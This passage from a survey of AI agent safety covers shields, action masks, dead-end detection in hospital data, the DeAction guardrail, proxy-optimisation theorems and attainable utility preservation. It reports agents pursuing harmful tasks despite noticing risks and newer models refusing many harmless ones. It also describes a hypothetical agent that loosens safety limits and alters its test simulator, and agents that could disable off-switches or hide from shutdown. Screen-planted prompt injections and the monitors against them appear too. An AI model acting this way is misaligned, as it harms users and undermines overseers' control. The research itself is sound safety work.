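4. It starts again with that prohibition. If every action in some state is forbidden, that state counts as a dead end too, and the planner works backwards from there.

Each prohibition follows from a real dead end, so the filter never removes a step that an acceptable policy needs. But PR2's standard of acceptability is so strict that it would forbid the steam cleaner however rarely it ruined the counters. If every way to the goal carries such a risk, PR2 reports that there is no solution.

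PR2 is more cautious with prohibitions that may not apply. Its distance estimate is based on FF's, and a relaxed plan may include an action that could be forbidden when the robot reaches it. If PR2 removed all such actions, it might mistake a good state for a dead end, since the robot may, for example, have dried its gripper before it needs to lift the jar. PR2 therefore keeps these actions in the calculation and adds a penalty to the estimate. It removes an action only in states where the prohibition definitely applies.

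Muise and colleagues compared PR2 with four other planners on 800 problems from 18 domains. They scored each planner by adding up the share of problems it solved in each domain, so the maximum score was 18. PR2 scored 17.75, and the next best planner, its predecessor PRP, scored 13.65. When they switched off PR2's new features one at a time, removing the adjusted distance estimate lowered its score the most, by 2.84.

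PR2's guarantee covers only the goal it is given. If the goal doesn't mention the medicine, a kitchen without medicine is not a dead end, so PR2 need not forbid throwing the medicine out. A robot that considers several completions could run the check for each one and block any action that makes one of them unreachable. That would protect the medicine if at least one completion on the robot's list requires keeping it.

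## Filtering the actions of learned agents

PR2 can forbid a robot to lift the jar with a wet gripper because its model lists a broken jar among the possible results. Learned agents often have no such model, so their designers have to build a filter from something else, such as a rough model of the dangerous parts, a record of past runs, or a language model that reads each action before the agent takes it.

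### Masks and shields

An action mask marks each action as permitted or forbidden in the current state. A learned policy usually gives every action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) describes the usual method, which replaces the score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, making its probability practically zero. If the robot rates three actions equally and the mask forbids one, the probabilities change from ⅓ each to ½, ½ and 0.

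*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) points out that calculating the mask can be the slowest part of the computation. The current alternative is to let the agent try forbidden actions and penalise it through the reward, but agents learn badly this way. One attempt could settle whether the rules permit an action, because the answer is fixed. But when the penalty is mixed into a reward that also varies by chance, the agent may need many attempts to notice it.

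A shield derives the mask from a safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield from the rule and a simplified model of the environment before learning starts. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which the car can no longer stop in time. The model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, but it must allow for every danger that could arise in the real environment.

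Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version for actions with uncertain results. It gives each action a risk:

risk(s,a) = the sum, over next states s′, of P(s′|s,a) × (the lowest achievable chance of a violation from s′).

The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. The designer supplies the safety rule, the threshold and a probabilistic model. Before training, a program computes the risk of every action in every state once. A pre-shield gives the agent a mask of the permitted actions. If every action is too risky, it permits only the least risky one. A post-shield lets the agent choose an action and replaces it if it is too risky, for example with standing still.

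With a post-shield, the agent should learn from the action that took place, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Otherwise, if a robot proposes lifting the jar and the shield makes it dry its gripper instead, the robot may conclude that lifting is safe.

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a dry gripper has a 2% chance of dropping the jar on each lift, and δ is 5%. Every lift passes, because the formula assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards, which here means never lifting the jar again. Over 50 lifts, the chance of a broken jar is about 64%.

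The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping a budget, which is the risk of a violation that the agent may still take. With a budget of 5%, the robot can lift the jar twice. It may then randomly choose to lift it a third time, with a probability of at most 0.54.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues mainly address a different problem, that designers rarely know the probabilities. If the robot has lifted the jar ten times without dropping it, the obvious estimate of the risk is zero, and a shield based on that would always permit lifting. But even a gripper that drops the jar 26% of the time would complete ten lifts without a drop about 5% of the time. Their shield instead calculates the risk using the worst value in a range that very probably contains the true probability. By the same reasoning, it would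 take 59 lifts without a drop to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5%. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates could break the safety rule, whereas theirs kept to it, and the agent lost less reward as the data grew.

The data has to come from earlier runs or a simulator, because a shield that forbids lifting also stops the robot from learning how risky lifting is. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates as the agent learns and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration.

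### Learning dead ends from hospital records

Researchers can't let an agent experiment on intensive care patients, but hospitals record which treatments patients received and who survived. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used such records to learn which treatments to avoid. They argue that this takes less data than finding the best treatment, which requires knowing how all the alternatives would turn out.

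Their method, dead-end discovery, learns two value functions, both without discounting:

- **Q_D** uses a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. With the best possible treatment afterwards, −Q_D(s,a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a.
- **Q_R** uses a reward of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. It gives the highest achievable probability of recovery.

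If every patient either dies or recovers, perfect estimates of death and recovery would carry the same information. Real estimates contain errors, so the recovery estimate serves as a check on the death estimate.

The security condition limits how often a policy may choose a risky treatment. If a treatment leads to death or a dead end with probability at least λ, the policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy meets this condition for every λ if

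π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a).

For example, if a treatment has an 80% risk, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

This condition is much looser than a mask. The steam cleaner from the earlier example ruins the counters three times in ten, so the robot may use it up to 70% of the time, even though the usual routine has no risk. The condition is also impossible to meet in a dead end, where the limit for every action is zero but the probabilities must add up to 1.

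For the hospital data, Fatemi and colleagues instead raised a red flag on a treatment if Q_D was at or below −0.25 and Q_R was at or below 0.75. These thresholds would also flag the steam cleaner. To flag a patient's state, they applied the same thresholds to the median over all 25 treatment options. A red flag on a patient therefore means that about half the options look at least this risky, though the patient may still survive.

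The data covered 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on 2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors whom they had left out of training.

| Red flag | Non-survivors | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| On a treatment, 24 hours before death | More than 12% of treatments | 0.6% |
| On the patient's state, 48 hours before death | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| On the patient's state, for more than 8 hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

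There were over nine times as many survivors as non-survivors, so even a tiny false positive rate can mean many false flags relative to correct ones. The percentages in the second row correspond to about 8 patients who died and 5 who recovered, so an early flag is weak evidence of a dead end. A flag that lasts more than eight hours is much stronger evidence, with about 92 deaths to 13 recoveries.

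Records also can't prove that a death was unavoidable, since nobody tried the other treatments. Sicker patients tend to receive stronger drugs, which can make the drugs look harmful. Fatemi and colleagues didn't test the method on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review its advice, and they warn against using it on its own to withhold treatment.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average outcome with the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. This average can't be higher than the ordinary one, so it tends to fall below a threshold sooner. On the sepsis data, the method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%.

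### A guardrail for computer-use agents

Hospital records show which patients died, but an agent that organises someone's files has no comparable list of bad endings. Ning and colleagues therefore use a language model to judge whether each action fits the user's request. They tested this guardrail, DeAction, on their 2,264 labelled steps. It works as follows:

1. A quick check approves an action if it is clearly a normal step toward the user's goal.
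2. Any other action gets a fuller analysis. The model looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences and compares them with the request.
3. If the action still looks misaligned, the guardrail sends the analysis to the agent, which proposes another action. The agent can revise up to three times.

The table compares DeAction with two earlier methods, all using GPT-5.1 Thinking. Task Shield breaks the request and the action into simple instructions and compares them. InferAct guesses what task the agent is doing and compares it with the request. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are misaligned, recall is the share of misaligned actions the method flags, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

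| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Good actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 62.3 | 44% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 66.9 | 37% |
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 82.8 | 7% |

If every flag ended the run, even DeAction would stop too many good runs. Assuming that errors are independent, an agent that takes 20 good steps would finish without a false alarm only about a quarter of the time. With Task Shield, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000. Precision would also be lower in ordinary use, where misaligned steps are probably rarer than in the test, which had 44%. If only 5% of steps were misaligned and the error rates stayed the same, just 37% of DeAction's flags would be correct.

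Such a filter is usable because the agent gets a chance to revise its actions. Ning and colleagues ran three agents with and without DeAction on ordinary tasks and on tasks where attackers had planted instructions on the screen. DeAction used the faster GPT-5.1 Instant here.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed (without, with) | Successful attacks (without, with) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9%, 40.7% | 60%, 6% |
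| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 26.0%, 30.7% | 42%, 4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0%, 39.6% | 32%, 2% |

OpenCUA completed 36.6% of ordinary tasks with Task Shield and 36.5% with InferAct. False alarms therefore lowered its completion rate by less than three percentage points, probably because both methods also let it try again. However, the methods made it much slower.

An average step lasted 28.1 seconds, of which DeAction took 7.2. The quick check approved 45% of actions in 3.2 seconds on average. DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent corrected its action in 78% of those.

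The results were strongest for attacks, where the malicious instruction is often visible on the screen. The agent's own mistakes were harder to detect.

### Agents that carry on regardless

A separate filter would be less important if agents reliably noticed such problems themselves. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) tests this with 90 computer tasks. In some, the harm is visible only in context, as when an agent shares meeting notes that include private remarks. In others, the agent has to guess. For example, a user asks it to run the script that tidies a folder, but there are two, and one deletes everything. The rest have contradictory or impossible goals, such as protecting confidential files by letting everyone read and edit them.

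Across nine models, agents set out to do something undesirable in 80.8% of runs, a behaviour Shayegani and colleagues call blind goal-directedness, and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do so least often, in 63.3% of runs. Llama-3.2-11B carried it out least often, in 17.7% of runs, but only because it was less capable. It had tried in 88.8%. The researchers had refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it happens in everyday use.

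Safety prompts helped but were not sufficient. One prompt told agents to consider safety, feasibility and context, and a second added an instruction to pause and reflect before each step. The second lowered GPT-4.1's rate of bad intentions from 84.4% to 44.4% and Claude Opus 4's from 63.3% to 21.1%. Some agents stated the risk and still went ahead. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure and recommended safer ones, then set the insecure ones.

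Some newer models behave very differently. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in which every screen looks harmless on its own but the combination is dangerous. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa visit for a client. The spa's page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and the client's record says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task also has a harmless version, such as one in which the water is at 32 °C.

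| Model and reasoning setting | Did the harmful task | Completed the harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, none | 91.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high | 47.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high | 17.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The Claude and GPT models almost never did the harmful task, but also left many harmless ones undone. GPT-6.1 Sol's low rate at the high setting is weak evidence of caution, since it usually ran out of steps. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped before booking in 20.9% of harmless tasks. These tasks differ from those in *Just Do It!?*, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Newer models can also still waste effort. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 Max once took 59 steps unrelated to its goal.

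Zhou and colleagues also found that models often detect a danger but don't act on it. When they showed DeepSeek models all the relevant pages together and let them reason, the models' answer was to stop in at least 90% of the harmful tasks and at most 15% of the harmless ones. Yet the same models, working as agents, had carried out many of the harms they flagged in this test.

Asking the agent just before the final click whether to proceed helped much less, lowering the rate of harmful bookings by 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. When the crucial fact was in an email the agent had read several screens earlier, the agent said to stop in only 2% to 14% of harmful tasks. As with the bleach and the vinegar, a judge needs the relevant facts from the whole run. A warning with the same wording prevented far more harm in the user's instruction than in an email on the screen.

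### Undoing a mistake

If an agent could reliably undo its errors, a filter would not have to catch every one. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests this by taking successful runs, pushing them off course by one or five steps, and checking whether agents can restore the earlier state. A recovery counts only if the screen matches and the rest of the original run works when replayed. The replay catches hidden changes, such as an altered settings file.

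Agents rarely returned to an earlier state without instructions to do so. With up to two steps to recover, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state 27% of the time, GPT-5.4 18% and the open model EvoCUA-32B about 1%. With up to ten steps, Claude's rate fell to 6%. This may be partly because an agent that fixes its mistake and then continues with the task has left the earlier state, which the test counts as a failure. When Bang and colleagues told the agents to return to a particular state, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average.

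A system that detected errors and triggered recovery had only a small effect on success at whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 38.8% to 41.6%. EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, because its failed attempts to go back often made things worse. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the changes are about as large as the variation between runs.

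### Block, revise or ask

When a filter flags an action, it can block the action, have the agent revise it, or ask the principal. Sometimes the best choice is to let a doubtful action through. Suppose flags are right 37% of the time and a question takes the principal two minutes to answer. If the agent wants to move a file to the trash and putting it back takes a minute, the principal loses an average of 0.37 minutes when the agent goes ahead, so asking isn't worthwhile. If the agent wants to permanently delete a file that took five hours to write, the average loss is 111 minutes. Asking before that deletion is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.7%.

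Revision is a good first response because it takes seconds and doesn't interrupt anyone. It works best when the agent can drop the doubtful part and still do the job, for example by extracting the subtitles without deleting the video. But every revision gives a bad action another chance to pass the filter. A filter that catches 77% of misaligned actions would catch four in a row only 35% of the time, if its errors were independent. For an irreversible step, it is safer to limit the number of revisions and then ask.

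| Flagged step | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, with another way to do the job | Putting the jars on the clean counter when there is a free table | Revise |
| Reversible, with no other way | Emptying the fridge to clean it | Go ahead, or ask if undoing it would take long |
| Irreversible, and right only if the principal wants it | Throwing out the medicine | Ask, and leave it alone until she answers |
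| Harmful whatever she wants | Pouring vinegar onto bleach | Block |

Blocking is also appropriate for an irreversible step when nobody is available to answer and waiting is safe. The agent can often first replace an irreversible step with a reversible one, such as saving an email as a draft or putting the medicine on a cool shelf.

A step is reversible in practice only if something can reliably reverse it. The agents in *Lost in Recovery* often failed to restore an earlier state, so a designer shouldn't count a step as reversible just because a skilled person could undo it. It is much safer to rely on a backup that ordinary software can restore.

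## When progress on the stated part damages the rest

A filter that checks one step at a time can catch a robot about to throw out the medicine, but it is less likely to catch damage that builds up over many ordinary steps. Such damage can happen when the stated and unstated parts of an objective need the same time, money or space, because the agent can keep improving the stated part by taking from the unstated part.

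### Ten hours of cleaning and cooking

Suppose a household robot can work ten hours a week. It spends one hour cleaning and one hour cooking, and is idle for the other eight. The principal cares about both jobs, but with diminishing returns: going from one hour to two is worth as much to her as going from four to eight. Her true utility is ln x₁ + ln x₂, where x₁ is the hours of cleaning and x₂ the hours of cooking. But she tells the robot only to clean as much as it can, so the stated objective is x₁.

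| | Cleaning (hours) | Cooking (hours) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Six minutes of cooking | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 36 seconds of cooking | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The first stretch is progress, since the robot cleans more and cooks no less. After that, every extra minute of cleaning takes time away from cooking. By the third row, the principal is slightly worse off than at the start, despite getting almost ten times as much cleaning. The last move adds about five minutes of cleaning but lowers her utility by 2.29, so it is counterproductive even though the stated measure is still rising. The best split would be five hours of each, which would give a utility of 3.22.

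### Why the unmentioned attribute falls

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the same thing can happen with far more than two attributes. In its model, the principal cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. The robot is given a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so all the attributes draw on shared resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually maximizes the proxy.

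Their first theorem concerns where this process ends:

*If the state settles down as the robot optimises the proxy, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum.*

To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum when the robot finished. The robot could lower it a little without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the robot can't have finished.

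This doesn't yet show that the principal ends up worse off, because the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives the condition under which they don't:

*For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.*

In this setting, a compact set is one that includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Compactness here means roughly that any change to the world becomes either impossible or undesirable if the robot takes it far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy, every utility level u, however low, and every unmentioned attribute, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility to u or below, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough.

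The cleaning robot example shows why. If we set u = 0, the principal's utility at the start, then the most cleaning in any split at least this good for her is about 9.899 hours. This maximum exists by compactness. The robot can clean for longer by cooking a little less, but every split with more cleaning than this is worse for her than the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler condition that is sufficient for compactness. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

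(∂U/∂xᵢ) / (∂C/∂xᵢ),

which is roughly how much utility the next unit of resources would bring if the robot spent it on that attribute. Here it is 1/xᵢ. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if raising an attribute always costs at least some fixed amount per unit. Diminishing returns are common, so the worry isn't confined to odd cases.

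### What the theorems assume

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second theorem depends heavily on how low the minimum is. If the household requires the robot to cook for at least 12 minutes a week, the robot ends up cleaning for 9.8 hours and cooking for 0.2 hours. The principal's utility is then 0.67, which is still higher than at the start, even though compactness holds.

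Neth also argues that requiring compactness excludes too much, because compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling the principal's utility to lie between 0 and 1 would not change which of any two outcomes she prefers, and the robot would do her the same harm, but the theorem would no longer apply.

He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves the principal worse off than if the robot had done nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the minimum for cooking is below about six minutes. The condition seems better suited to the question, because it compares the result with the starting point and needs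 only a ranking of states. But someone still has to judge whether the neglected attribute matters enough for every such state to be worse.

Two further assumptions limit how far the theorems apply to ordinary instructions. The first is that every attribute competes with the others. If the robot has to lift the medicine out of the fridge and put it back, keeping it takes time that the robot could spend on cleaning. If keeping it took no extra time, the robot would have no reason under this argument to throw it out. The second assumption is that a higher proxy score is always better. "Clean as much as you can" fits this assumption because it has no stopping point, but Parmar's goal of a clean kitchen has six conditions, and the robot has nothing more to gain once they all hold.

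The results also concern the long run, so they don't show how soon the harm begins. An incomplete objective can do a lot of good before then, as it did in the first eight hours of extra cleaning.

### Naming every attribute isn't enough

A natural response is to list everything that matters. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose objective rises with every attribute the principal cares about but may weigh them differently from the principal. The paper calls an objective η-catastrophic if optimising it ever more powerfully brings the expected true value to η or below, whatever the starting point and method.

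Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic objective of this kind exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant and whose learned objective includes the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One point on the frontier has as many meals as possible and no satisfaction, and some objective that rises with both attributes has its maximum there.

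Suppose the cleaning robot counts an hour of cooking as worth half an hour of cleaning and maximises x₁ + ½x₂. Moving an hour from cooking to cleaning always raises the total, so the robot cuts cooking to its minimum, just as it did when cooking wasn't mentioned. The same wrong weight does little harm here if the objective also has the right diminishing returns. If the robot maximises ln x₁ + ½ ln x₂, it cleans for 6.67 hours and cooks for 3.33, and the principal's utility is 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22.

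The theorem's main limit is that it shows a harmful objective exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and it applies even more to their other results. In one, the agent's values may differ from people's in only a small share of states. They imagine an agent that controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives the highest value to the one that makes two trains crash. For Parmar's kitchen, a mistake about one state in 64 could be enough to cause harm.

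They prove that, in a continuous world, such an objective can pass any test that allows some disagreement, however small the allowed rate. The proof adds a narrow spike of high value at the worst possible state. They concede that this construction isn't particularly natural. The spike matters only if the agent can find that state and bring it about, which their model assumes by letting the agent's optimising power grow without limit.

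### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain to be safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator to keep passing its tests.

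Their main result is a lower bound on the number of bits:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here V† is the lowest performance that counts as safe. V̄ is the average true reward when a capable agent optimises an objective unrelated to what people want, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins with these two chances of heads, and it grows as safe outcomes become harder to find by luck. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would achieve it if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities.

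The factor 1/p is needed because the agent may be unable to bring about a particular safe outcome, so the objective has to identify alternatives. If any given outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the objective needs to identify about a million safe outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that an agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. However, the formula uses the number of bits needed to pick out a *safe* outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one in full. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a small data set. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or any given outcome is far less attainable than in this example.

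The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that breaking one jar is bad reveals nothing about breaking another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward, so that p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that grouping hardly lowers the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This seems doubtful for broad groups. "The kitchen is clean and the medicine is still there" covers a huge number of outcomes, and a competent robot could nearly always achieve one of them, so p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits.

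The result is more worrying for objectives where small differences between outcomes matter in unpredictable ways. It assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable, and it doesn't cover objectives that change as the agent works.

### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the principal change the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. Without a further assumption, the robot might sacrifice a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a stated one, and the principal would have to switch it off immediately to be safe. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that whatever it takes from one attribute goes into the attributes it has been told to improve.

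With an efficient robot, the principal can name the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities as the proxy. Any small gain in this proxy is provably a gain in true utility. When the robot has reached nine hours of cleaning and one of cooking, the sensitivities are 1/9 and 1, so she should tell it to cook more. If she keeps checking, she can stop it at five hours of each, the best split. But if the robot reorganises its whole week before she next checks, it may go straight to 9.9 hours of cooking and 0.1 of cleaning, returning her utility to −0.01. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the split slowly relative to how often she checks.

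With more attributes, this method can stall before it reaches the best state. Another version does reach it. At each step, that version specifies the most and least sensitive attributes and holds all the others fixed.

Either version requires the principal to know how much every attribute matters at every stage, including those she left out. Neth objects that someone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. He considers a less demanding policy of stopping the robot when things get worse overall and then looking for a better objective. For this, the principal only needs to sense whether things are getting better or worse. In the example, she would stop the robot when she noticed the meals beginning to shrink, and would keep most of the gain from the idle hours.

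But effects can be delayed or have other causes, as Neth notes. People may not notice the medicine is gone until someone needs it, and stopping the robot at that point won't bring it back. The policy also depends on the robot letting her switch it off.

### Keeping other goals within reach

If the robot could hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, any progress on the stated part would be real progress. In the example, it would stop at nine hours of cleaning and one of cooking. But nobody can give it the full list of attributes to hold fixed. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a substitute called attainable utility preservation (AUP), in which the agent tries not to change how well it could pursue a range of other goals.

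The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns the action value Q. The penalty for action a in state s is

penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and the sum runs over the auxiliary rewards. The agent then maximises

R(s,a) − λ × penalty(s,a) / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅).

R is the stated reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing the penalty by the total value of doing nothing keeps it from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

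Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and one of them requires the medicine. Throwing the medicine out lowers that goal's value to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty is 10. Dividing this by the total of 30 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a loss of about 0.22 in reward. If throwing out the medicine saves only a moment's work, the robot will probably keep it.

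Random goals can protect things that nobody mentioned. An irreversible action makes some states unreachable, and many random reward functions will give some of those states a high value, so the agent incurs a penalty even if nobody listed medicine as important. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough in grid worlds where an agent could, for example, permanently push a crate into a corner. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested the method in SafeLife, a much larger set of worlds, where a single random goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects.

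The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. If the agent expects its designers to switch it off, hiding would leave it better able to pursue those goals than being switched off would, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding.

AUP requires very little information about the unstated part of the objective, but it does require a safe default action, which raises all the problems of choosing a baseline discussed earlier. Comparing each action with a single step of inaction can also miss delayed effects. In one test, the agent had two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so the comparison showed almost no difference. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch was 1 instead of 250, and the simplest version of AUP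 failed the test. The proposed remedy is to use a model to compare outcomes over several steps.

In an interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised another problem, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes it. AUP penalises the agent for closing the door, because saving the vase changes what the agent could achieve compared with doing nothing. Turner had no solution. A kitchen robot that has opened the fridge would have the same reason to leave it open while the medicine spoils.

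The penalty also concerns what the *robot* can achieve, which may differ from what the principal can. If the robot puts the medicine on a shelf that only it can reach, it has lost nothing. Turner replies that the principal is still protected if she can correct the robot and tell it to fetch the medicine. That is reasonable if she knows where the medicine is and the robot is available when she needs it.

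AUP doesn't solve the problem of the ten hours. Its baseline is a robot standing idle, which doesn't cook either. After an hour of cleaning, the robot can still cook as well as before, so the penalty does little to stop it from neglecting the meals. The method is better at preventing irreversible losses than at dividing limited time.

A designer also can't demand a penalty of zero. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier essay on AUP, argues that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. The designer therefore has to allow some impact, and Turner worried in the interview that competing firms would keep raising the amount they allow.

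### Aiming for enough

Another approach is to stop maximising the stated part. An aspiration-based agent aims for a set level of the stated measure and has no reason to exceed it. If the principal asks for nine hours of cleaning, the robot can use its idle time and leave the cooking alone. She doesn't need to know exactly where more cleaning becomes harmful, because any level up to about 9.9 hours can leave her better off than at the start.

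But a target for cleaning doesn't determine how much the robot cooks. If she asks for five hours of cleaning, the robot can meet the target while cooking for 36 seconds, which gives a utility of about −3.0. The robot has no reason to prefer or avoid this option, so it needs a way to choose among the options that meet the target.

One possibility is to choose at random. Cross and colleagues recommend exploring a related design, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the very best. The table compares these methods when cooking time can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The quantilizers' options are all the ways of dividing the full ten hours, with every split equally likely.

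| How the robot chooses | Average true utility | Chance of ending worse than the start |
|---|---|---|
| As much cleaning as possible | Falls without limit | 100% |
| At random from the best 1% for cleaning | −1.0 | 100% |
| At random from the best 10% for cleaning | 1.25 | 10% |
| Five hours of cleaning, random cooking time up to five hours | 2.22 | 4% |
| Five hours of cleaning, cooking left at one hour | 1.61 | 0% |

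The difference between 1% and 10% shows how much depends on the setting. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information an objective can carry, however low, some objective within that limit, optimised to some degree, does better on average than the best policy chosen without any information. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't specify which degree of optimisation to use, and finding it requires some knowledge of where the unstated losses begin.

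Random choice works well here because most ways of dividing the hours include a fair amount of cooking. It would work badly for the contents of a fridge, where most random arrangements are worse than the current one. Leaving everything else as it was is usually safer, but that again requires a harmless default.

The wording of the target matters too. A robot told to *average* five hours of cleaning could alternate between weeks of 9.99 hours and weeks of 0.01, and spend the rest of its time cooking. It would meet the target exactly, but the principal's utility would be −2.30 every week. If she instead tells it to make as sure as possible that it reaches five hours, it is again maximising something, now the probability of success. It might refuse to cook until it has finished cleaning, in case something delays it. She could avoid this by also setting a target for the probability, such as 95%.

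Even a target that the robot can meet with certainty covers only the result it names, so it doesn't protect the medicine.
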